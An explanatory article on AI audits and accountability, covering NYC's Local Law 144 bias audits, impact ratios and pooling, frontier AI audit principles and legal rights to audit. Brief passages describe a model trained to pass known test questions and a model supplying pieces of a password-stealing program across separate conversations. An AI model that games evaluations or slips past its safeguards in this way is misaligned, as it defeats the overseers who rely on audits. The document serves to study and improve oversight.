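# What an AI audit needs before it can hold anyone to account

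## What an AI audit is, and when it supports accountability

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The system may be a tool that ranks job applicants or picks out welfare claims for investigation, or it may be frontier AI, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Employers, public agencies and AI companies commission audits, and a few laws now require them.

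Finding a fault does not by itself hold anyone to account. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They identified 211 adverse findings that might point to a credible safety hazard, judged by the AI developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model that the company credited to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 in some way, but only one case led to binding action. The study counts public documents, so a company that quietly fixed its model looks the same as one that ignored the report.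 Nobody outside the company can tell the two apart either, which is a good part of the accountability problem.

### Audits, evaluations and assurance

An *evaluation* measures what a system does, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice, and doesn't require a pass mark. An *audit* compares such measurements, and often documents and interviews, against criteria and reaches a conclusion. *Assurance* is the broader process of giving other people justified confidence in a system, and it can include audits, tests and certificates.

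Practitioners do not keep to these distinctions. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, Bogen (2025) noted that "auditing" and "assurance" usually imply some independent analysis, while work called evaluation can use nearly identical techniques. She preferred to sort the work by whether it aims to inform people about a system, evaluate whether its safeguards are adequate, communicate its effects, or change somebody's behaviour. She observed that nearly all of these goals rest on the assumption that the work will somehow lead an institution to reduce the risks it uncovers. People disagree a great deal about how an assessment would bring that about.

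Some researchers define "audit" more strictly. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, adopts a definition by Abeba Birhane and colleagues that requires an audit to be independent and to aim at accountability. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems assembled from several components, sets three conditions: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and tests of the whole system for risks that arise at that level. Most of the audits in the review lacked an external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. Since about two thirds of these audits were only concepts or proposals, the findings are better evidence about the research literature than about commercial practice. The broader definition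 at the head of this section also counts an organisation's examination of itself as an audit, so independence has to be checked rather than assumed.

Auditors also do two different jobs. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research writing on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes generating facts, such as by testing a model for dangerous capabilities, from analysing evidence, such as by reviewing a company's own risk report. He doubts that the same organisation should always do both, because they require different skills. An audit can involve either job, but a conclusion about a whole company will rest mostly on facts that the auditor did not produce.

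### Who audits whom

Suppose a city buys a program that scores welfare claims for likely fraud. The company that built it is the *developer*, and the city, which uses it on people, is the *deployer*. The *auditor* may examine either, and the organisation it examines is the *auditee*. The audit's *payer* may be the auditee, a regulator or a charitable foundation. The *forum* is the body the auditee must answer to, perhaps a court, a regulator, the city council or (more loosely) the public.

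In a *first-party* audit the organisation examines itself. In a *second-party* audit a customer or contractor with a stake in the result does the work, and in a *third-party* audit an outsider with no stake does it. These labels are not applied consistently. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, quotes advocacy groups that class contracted vendors as second-party auditors. Yet a firm that calls itself a third-party auditor may well be paid by the organisation it audits. It is more useful to ask, as Bogen does, whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the inquiry covers, what the auditor may ask, and whether anyone else sees the findings.

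AI companies sometimes bring in outsiders to help with testing rather than to check on them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, and its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes some assessments meant to supply specialist expertise or extra hands during intensive testing. This can make a model safer, but the outsiders are then working as temporary staff, and the company does not have to answer to them.

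Auditors can have four kinds of access to an AI system. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. That is enough to submit the same welfare claim under two names and compare the scores. *Grey-box* access adds some internal signals or settings, such as the probabilities of different outputs, or a version of the model without its safeguards. The auditor can then see how close the system came to giving a different answer, or what it could do if the safeguards failed. *White-box* access lets the auditor inspect and test the model's internals, such as its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The auditor can then look for the mechanism that produced a result. *Outside-the-box* access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results and staff. An auditor might learn from these that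 the developer knew about a fault before selling the program.

AI auditing began outside the companies, with researchers who tested online platforms without the owners' help. Miranda Bogen, then a policy analyst at the research group Upturn, co-wrote work on how Facebook's ad delivery could lead to biased outcomes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She later led responsible AI strategy at Facebook's parent company, Meta, including efforts to measure and reduce bias. Large technology companies took up internal and contracted audits more widely, and in 2023 advocacy groups quoted by NTIA complained that such audits tended to strengthen industry leaders and undercut regulators. Researchers were also planning a more formal system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) cites a 2022 paper by Inioluwa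 Deborah Raji and colleagues on how to design third-party audits for AI. Governments then began to require audits. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), and Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

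### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" began with something close to an audit. In 1085 William I of England ordered property holders in his realm to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens recounts this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, to show how much the word's meaning has changed. Citizens now expect to hold the authorities to account, and the term covers almost any kind of good conduct. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later called this broad sense accountability as a virtue and distinguished it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account.

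Accountability as a mechanism is the useful sense for judging audits. In the 2007 article, Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements must be present. A company that publishes documents for anyone to read is transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable on that ground, because no particular forum has to examine them. Consulting people before a decision is not enough either, because accountability concerns past conduct, although an actor who expects questions later may well behave better now.

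Bovens insisted that consequences must be possible, even if the forum never imposes any. For him, this possibility separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He avoided the word "sanctions" because a forum may also reward, and because the word would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries secure redress without the power to punish. Bad publicity or a veto can count as a consequence.

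Someone other than the examiner can impose the consequences. Bovens pointed out that audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so parliament has to press the minister, who presses the agency. An AI auditor without enforcement powers likewise needs a forum with some power over the auditee, however good its work.

Whether voluntary audits support accountability is harder to judge. Bovens accepted that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, and gave voluntary audits as an example. He also wrote that the actor must feel obliged, "instead of being at liberty to provide any account whatsoever". An AI company that invites an auditor in, and can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results, has chosen to be audited but is less clearly obliged to give an account.

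He was writing about public bodies, but two of the problems he described apply to AI companies with little change. Under the *problem of many eyes*, an actor answers to several forums with different criteria. For example, a court may want to know whether a city's fraud program breaks discrimination law, while the council asks whether it saves money. Under the *problem of many hands*, so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. A forum can hold the whole organisation answerable, or its head, or every member, or each person in proportion to what they did. The first option is the simplest for an outsider because it does not require identifying individuals. It helps less when several organisations are involved, as when a city runs a program that a company built.

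### What breaks when a condition is missing

Bovens's definition describes the relation but not the work it requires. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge volume on accountability, quotes Olsen (2015) on that work: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and building the capacity to sanction it. An audit can contribute to most of these tasks, and it can fail at any of them. Suppose an auditor reports that the city's fraud program flags immigrants' claims twice as often as other people's.

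If nobody set the *criteria* beforehand, the city can reply that a twofold difference is acceptable, and the council has no standard for judging that reply. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the range of acceptable results, or the threshold for concern, before they run the test.

Without a *right to audit*, the report might not exist, because the city could have turned the auditor away or offered a less troublesome program to audit. This happens in milder forms with frontier AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who grant access to non-public information typically do so under one-off contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

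*Independence* matters because the auditor makes choices that readers of the report never see. An auditor who hopes for another contract from the city may choose an easier test or softer wording, and every number in the report can still be correct. *Competence* matters too, because even an honest auditor can clear a bad system if the test is poor. Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy (2026), in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, warn that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the field has yet to define the core knowledge its practitioners should share.

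Poor *access* limits what even a skilled auditor can establish. Brundage and his co-authors note that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld unwelcome results. More access does not by itself solve this, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The city could open its records to the auditor but leave out the logs for the month after a software update. An audit therefore needs *complete evidence*, or at least a way to notice gaps. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* points out that inadequate audits can hide a system's failings and lend it credibility, so an audit that misses the gap may do more harm than no audit.

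Even if the finding is sound, the disparity could come from the developer's training data, from the score at which the city chose to open an investigation, or from caseworkers who treat a flag as a verdict. Without a *traceable cause*, the developer, the city and the caseworkers can each blame the others. One remedy is to assign responsibilities before anything goes wrong. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a matrix that sets out each stakeholder's type and level of responsibility at every stage of a system's life, along with interview questions to check whether people met those responsibilities.

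The finding also has to reach someone who can use it. A post on LessWrong, *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, argues that confidentiality agreements must not keep assessment results from regulators. *Publication* in this sense requires that the forum gets enough information to question the auditee and that the public gets enough to see whether the forum did its job, but the auditor does not have to release everything.

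Finally, accountability requires *consequences*. If the council reads the report, agrees with it and leaves the program running unchanged, the audit has informed the council but held nobody to account. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, likewise argues that a company whose frontier model fails an evaluation should have to fix the model or keep it off the market, because otherwise the evaluation is only a gesture of good faith.

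### How this compares with two published accounts

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed published design for audits of frontier companies. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, now heads AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, and the paper has 47 other authors. They recommend eight design principles:

1. *Scope of risks.* Auditors cover deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.
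2. *Organisational perspective.* They examine the company as a whole, including its governance, its computing hardware and the systems it uses only internally.
3. *Levels of assurance.* They state how much confidence their conclusions deserve.
4. *Access.* They see enough non-public information to support those conclusions, under arrangements secure enough to satisfy the company.
5. *Continuous monitoring.* Findings lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.
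6. *Independent experts.* Auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing.
7. *Rigour.* They define their own metrics, guard their criteria against gaming, and let the company correct factual errors.
8. *Clarity.* They report in a standard structure, with a full version for boards and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version for outsiders.

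CDT approaches the subject from a civil rights perspective and with a good deal of suspicion. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. In an interview with Rubio-Licht published the same day in September 2026, Bogen, one of its authors, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She named measurement standards, channels for telling relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and clearly assigned responsibilities.

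Both accounts call for standards and for findings to be shared outside the company, and both warn against audits that become a checkbox exercise. The eight principles mostly address whether an audit's conclusion deserves belief. They also include a point that is missing from the welfare example, which treats the program as fixed. AI systems change constantly, so a conclusion that was right in March may mislead by April. Under the principles, a study of a single model can also miss risks that arise from how a company stores it, uses it internally or decides to release it.

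None of the eight principles, however, obliges a company to submit to an audit or to fix what an auditor finds. The paper proposes encouraging adoption through incentives, including insurance and government purchasing rules. Bogen's list adds the duty to fix problems and the allocation of responsibility, the conditions that the Belfer Center's figures suggest are most often missing. CDT's concern with everyday harms is also useful in choosing which risks to audit. According to Broadband Breakfast, CDT complains that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. An auditor could therefore follow every principle of good method and never look at the people whose welfare claims the program flagged.

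## Fixing what is audited and against which criteria

Before an auditor runs any tests, someone has to decide what the audit covers and what result would count against the auditee. If the criteria are set only after the results are known, the auditee can look for a more favorable measure. In the welfare example, if the city is told that its program flags immigrants' claims twice as often as other people's, it might answer that the proper comparison is the share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent, and that this share is the same in both groups. That is a reasonable measure of fairness, and the city may be right to prefer it. But if the council first hears of this measure after the other one came out badly, it cannot know whether the city chose it on its merits.

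An early decision is also fairer to the auditee, which can hardly try to meet a criterion it has never seen. Tomkowitz (2026) made this point for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objecting that several AI bills before the New York City Council would require compliance with standards that the bills either don't define or leave to later rulemaking. The Chamber also dislikes much of the package for other reasons.

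### Who sets the criteria

Criteria set by a legislature bind every auditee alike and can be enforced in court, but they cover only what the legislators had in mind. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks covered by AI companies' safety policies, two state laws on frontier developers (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All of them fully cover information security. The state laws omit harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, while the companies' policies and the EU code cover these harms only in part. An auditor who took every criterion from the state laws would have no reason to assess emotional dependence.

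A standards body can write more detailed technical rules than a legislature and revise them more easily, but the content of those rules depends heavily on who sits on the body. Brundage and his co-authors mention the Frontier Model Forum as one source of industry standards, and its members are the developers that auditors would hold to those standards.

The auditee can also supply the criteria. The Belfer Center's reviewers judged findings by the developers' own safety frameworks, and a company will struggle to disown a standard it published. But it can write a standard it already meets, or loosen it later. That is a reason to let auditors define their own metrics, as Brundage and his co-authors recommend, although an auditor the company chose and pays may not pick demanding ones. Under their proposal, the auditor checks the company's claims, then compares its practices with its own policies,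 applicable regulations and industry best practice.

Most real audits mix sources in a similar way, often with less thought. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen candidates, is the best-studied case. The law fixes one statistic. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules implementing the law let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

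### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), the law made New York the first jurisdiction to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

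The auditor starts from each group's *selection rate*, the share of its candidates whom the tool selects. The *impact ratio* compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 16 of 50 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.32, and the women's impact ratio is 0.32 ÷ 0.40 = 0.80. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women.

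US employers usually judge the result by the *four-fifths rule*. A ratio below 0.80 raises a presumption of *disparate impact*, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice falls harder on one group, and calls for a closer look. Wright and colleagues describe the rule as a convention ingrained in hiring practice, and a ratio above or below 0.80 does not settle whether an employer discriminated. In the example, if the tool selected one woman fewer, 15 of 50, the women's selection rate would drop to 0.30 and the ratio to 0.75, so a single decision would move the employer below the threshold. With so few women in the data, a gap of that size would also occur by chance about one time in five, even if the tool treated men and women alike.

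The city has not told auditors how to handle this. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in its official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that it has set no requirement for statistical significance. Auditors decide whether there is enough historical data. If there is not, they may use test data, for which the department has set no requirements either. They may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids ratios based on a handful of people but leaves the smallest groups unaudited. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

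Many tools score candidates and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are spread on either side of the median. They work at Holistic AI, which performs these audits. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But the ten highest scorers could all be men, and if the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues found that the measure could also fail on data from a real recruitment application.

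The largest gap in Local Law 144 is that it sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tells employers that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit shows, although federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply. An auditor can therefore do everything the law requires without concluding whether the tool is acceptable, and in that respect a "bias audit" is closer to an evaluation.

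In practice people borrow the missing threshold from the federal four-fifths rule, which the federal government is now withdrawing its support for. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has long applied. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims. In July the National Law Review reported that the EEOC also planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November. New York's auditors will still compute the ratio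 because the city's own rules require it, but a criterion borrowed from another government can lose its legal support even if the law that relies on it doesn't change.

### How pooling can hide a disparity

A single employer may have too few applicants for a useful ratio, so the city lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

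The arithmetic can go badly wrong. In the following example, employers X and Y use the same tool on two groups of applicants.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.40, for group B |
| Employer Y | 40 of 100 (40%) | 160 of 300 (53%) | 0.75, for group A |
| X and Y pooled | 90 of 200 (45%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 1.00 |

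Each employer falls below the four-fifths threshold, X by a wide margin. Their pooled data show perfect equality because X's disparity against group B and Y's against group A cancel out. Nobody has miscalculated or broken the city's rules. A group B applicant whom X rejected gains nothing from Y's preference for her group, but she would find a ratio of 1.00 on X's website.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) identifies this weakness in the city's guidance, whose worked example appears to merge data across positions and even across employers. The paper recommends calculating ratios for each position, as established employment standards already do. This makes the samples smaller and produces more false alarms like the one caused by one woman's rejection above. An auditor could reasonably publish both the merged and per-position ratios, so that readers can see where they disagree and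 ask why.

Averages can mislead within one organisation too. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency from registration through to hiring. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers found five disparities when they looked at separate stages and kinds of job. The ratio between the sexes was 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs, and salary gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. The paper argues that an audit under Local Law 144 would have missed all this. That slightly understates the law's reach, because it covers screening at any stage and an auditor in New York could well examine a shortlisting tool. However, the law would not require the auditor to separate full-time jobs from part-time ones.

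### What happened under Local Law 144

Wright and colleagues studied how employers responded to the law in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Through these searches and a follow-up survey of the employers, the team found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell candidates about a tool. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted a report. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

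The authors explain that nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of employers that posted nothing broke the law. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it has, or may have commissioned an audit and not published it. The authors call this state of public ignorance *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

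The definition of a covered tool makes it easy for an employer to say that its tool is not covered. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its staff. Two employers can lease the same program and only one of them will owe an audit, because the other reports that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview. The scope of the law therefore depends on how employers describe their own use of a tool. One employer posted an audit preceded by a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

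After removing duplicates, Wright and colleagues had 13 published reports containing 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. In a companion study, however, people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 before their study began. They consider selective publication consistent with their data, though the data cannot prove it.

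Employers have a financial motive to withhold a bad audit result. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that continues for a year could cost $547,500. A published ratio of 0.70 could serve as evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more, so a lawyer might well advise a client to risk the fine. The federal retreat from disparate impact could give employers less to fear from publishing a bad ratio, but also less reason to improve it.

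The city did little to counter that motive. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review that called enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Of the test calls they made to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the department.

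Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, give a fuller account for DCI Consulting, a firm that advises employers on these audits. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The department had made little use of its own formal procedures or the expertise of the city's technology office. It found one violation where the state auditors found 17 potential ones, which suggests that even a fixed criterion needs someone competent to apply it, though nobody has ruled on the 17.

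The review also missed employers that had published nothing, because its 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Under null compliance, though, such evidence would appear only if someone looked for it, and the department declined to start searching beyond complaints. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no power to do so, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely used it.

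The law appears not to have been amended since then, but the agency that enforces it has changed. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who built a reputation for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a strategy from Levine that emphasised enforcing existing laws. The council is considering a much broader bill, Introduction 2602, which would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system in the city. Tomkowitz complains that the bill doesn't adequately distinguish high-risk systems from low-risk ones. If the council passes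 it without specifying what a system must be valid for, it will repeat the central omission of Local Law 144 on a larger scale.

### What to audit at a frontier AI company

The pooled ratio of 1.00 was correct, but it was misleading about both employers. Brundage and colleagues describe similar mistakes in audits of frontier developers, which they call *abstraction errors*, where an auditor examines a part or a simplified version of something and treats the result as enough to judge the whole. They add that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, audit whatever is most legible instead of whatever carries the most risk. They describe four ways this happens.

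*Portfolio blindness* is the error of auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer runs many systems, including previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly report that the public chatbot is well controlled and never learn of an internal coding assistant that can change the company's servers.

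*Configuration drift* happens when the model stays the same but the settings around it change. Suppose an auditor tests an assistant that can only draft emails, and the developer later lets it send them. The assistant can now cause harm in a new way, so the audit result no longer applies to the product. Looser filters or a change in how requests are routed among models can have the same effect, so the auditor also has to confirm that the audited version matches the deployed one.

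The third error arises when each part of a system is safe but the whole is not. A model may refuse to write a program for stealing passwords, yet supply harmless-looking pieces of it in separate conversations. It may also behave well in a chat but badly once other software lets it carry out a long chain of actions. Brundage and his co-authors call this *non-compositional safety and security*. The reverse is also possible, because strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. A test of the model alone can therefore be too harsh or too lenient.

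The fourth, *boundary mismatch*, concerns security. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring but leave the servers that store the model's weights poorly guarded. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public service's protections. At least two frontier companies have reportedly already had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

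The authors cite these errors as a reason to audit the whole company. An auditor who examines its models, computing hardware and governance can also use each to check the others. Records of the company's chip use could reveal a large training run or an internal deployment that it never announced. If the company cannot account for its own computing, it may not fully understand what it is doing, or it may be hiding something. Knowing who wrote a safety report and what that person stood to gain helps the auditor decide how far to trust it.

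The argument about what a narrow audit cannot establish is persuasive, but a wide audit has its own problems. It needs access that companies rarely grant, and the authors concede that the two highest of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. Criteria also get vaguer as the scope grows. An auditor can tell exactly when an impact ratio falls below 0.80, but nobody has a comparable number for a company's safety culture. And an auditor who gives a single verdict on a whole company can repeat the pooling error by letting good security and careful governance offset one dangerous product.

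The paper does not reject narrower audits, provided their conclusions take account of the wider company. In practice, an auditor who has examined one chatbot should report on that chatbot and name the systems left out, and an auditor who has examined a whole company should keep the result for each part visible. Even the company-wide audit described in the paper covers only harms that can be linked directly to something the company did or failed to do. It leaves out slower effects, such as the loss of skills among people who hand their analytical work to AI.

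### Fixed criteria or the auditor's judgement

New York's fixed criteria made it possible for others to compare and check audits. Because every auditor had to report the same statistic, Wright and colleagues could compare 386 ratios from 13 reports. The Comptroller's staff could likewise check published audits against the law's requirements and dispute the department's reading of them. Both would have been much harder if each auditor had used its own definition of fairness.

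The same experience shows how people get around a fixed criterion. An employer can describe its tool as out of scope, choose a favourable pool of data or decline to post the result, all without changing the tool. A frontier developer that knows the test questions can also train its model to do well on those and little else. One way to prevent this is to publish the criterion but keep the test items secret. A company might know that its model must refuse a certain kind of request in 99 of 100 attempts, without knowing how the auditor will word the requests.

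An auditor with more discretion can investigate a risk that no rule-maker foresaw, or split the figures by type of job because something in them looks odd. But the auditee can then dismiss an unwelcome conclusion as one person's opinion. Two auditors may also disagree about the same system, and a forum without its own expertise has little basis for deciding between them. An auditor who wants to please the auditee can also use discretion to be lenient, and nobody can show that a rule was broken.

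Another possibility is to fix what auditors must disclose and leave them freer in how they test. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) cites earlier work by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, who argued that auditing suffers less from a lack of methods than from a lack of agreed standards for what a report must contain. The paper proposes nine required fields. In the cases behind the proposal, the published rate and another figure the audit had already computed supported opposite conclusions. The extra work is modest because some fields only record how the auditor specified the audit, while others need a single rerun or apply existing measures to combined groups, such as women of one ethnicity. Such a disclosure standard would make it harder to publish only the flattering figure, though it would not stop an employer from leasing a biased tool.

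How much to fix should depend on what is being audited. Hiring tools are numerous and do similar work, their auditors vary in skill, and employers have used the main statistic for decades, so a fixed measure makes sense. It should preferably come with a threshold that triggers some duty, a separate figure for each employer and position, and a definition of scope that the employer can't evade. Frontier companies are few and their systems change from month to month, so a year-old list of tests may miss the current main danger. Brundage and his co-authors propose a standard process for these companies, within which auditors choose the methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge.

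Auditors can keep that freedom and still set their criteria beforehand if they write them down before testing, then date and explain every later change. An auditor who discovers the internal coding assistant halfway through should be able to add it to the audit. If readers can see when and why the auditor added it, they will not mistake the addition for a search for a worse result. They will also notice if the auditor dropped a system shortly after its first bad score.

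## Securing a legal right to audit

A company can turn away an auditor, even one with excellent criteria. The auditor's recourse depends on the legal basis of the audit. The company may have agreed to the audit voluntarily, a statute may require the company to hire an auditor, or a regulator may have the power to examine the system directly. Researchers can also test a system without asking permission.

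| Basis of the audit | What the auditor can demand | Who controls publication | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Whatever the company grants | Usually the company | The auditor can only enforce a contract, if there is one |
| Duty to be audited (Illinois) | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The company, which must publish the report but may redact it | The state attorney general can seek a penalty |
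| Regulator's own power (EU AI Act) | Access to the model by technical means, including source code | The regulator, subject to confidentiality rules | The regulator can impose a fine |
| No permission | Nothing | The researcher | The company can close the researcher's account or sue |

### Voluntary agreements

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team is to check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are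 fixed.

The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to hold the first board committee meeting by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

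These dates let a company hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. That does little harm if the auditor waits for the standards or, better, criticises a draft of them. A larger difficulty is that the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what it intends, so a filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests is operating as intended if it stops half.

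The four layers also let the company decide what the auditor can access, and they don't mention publication. The auditor reports to a committee of the board, which is a kind of forum but sits inside the company being audited. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The administration announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

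The accord still has some value. Six competitors have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their controls, and in January anyone can ask them whom they hired. A company that falsely told its customers it had passed an audit could also face a deceptive-practices case under ordinary consumer law. The accord says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called them a start.

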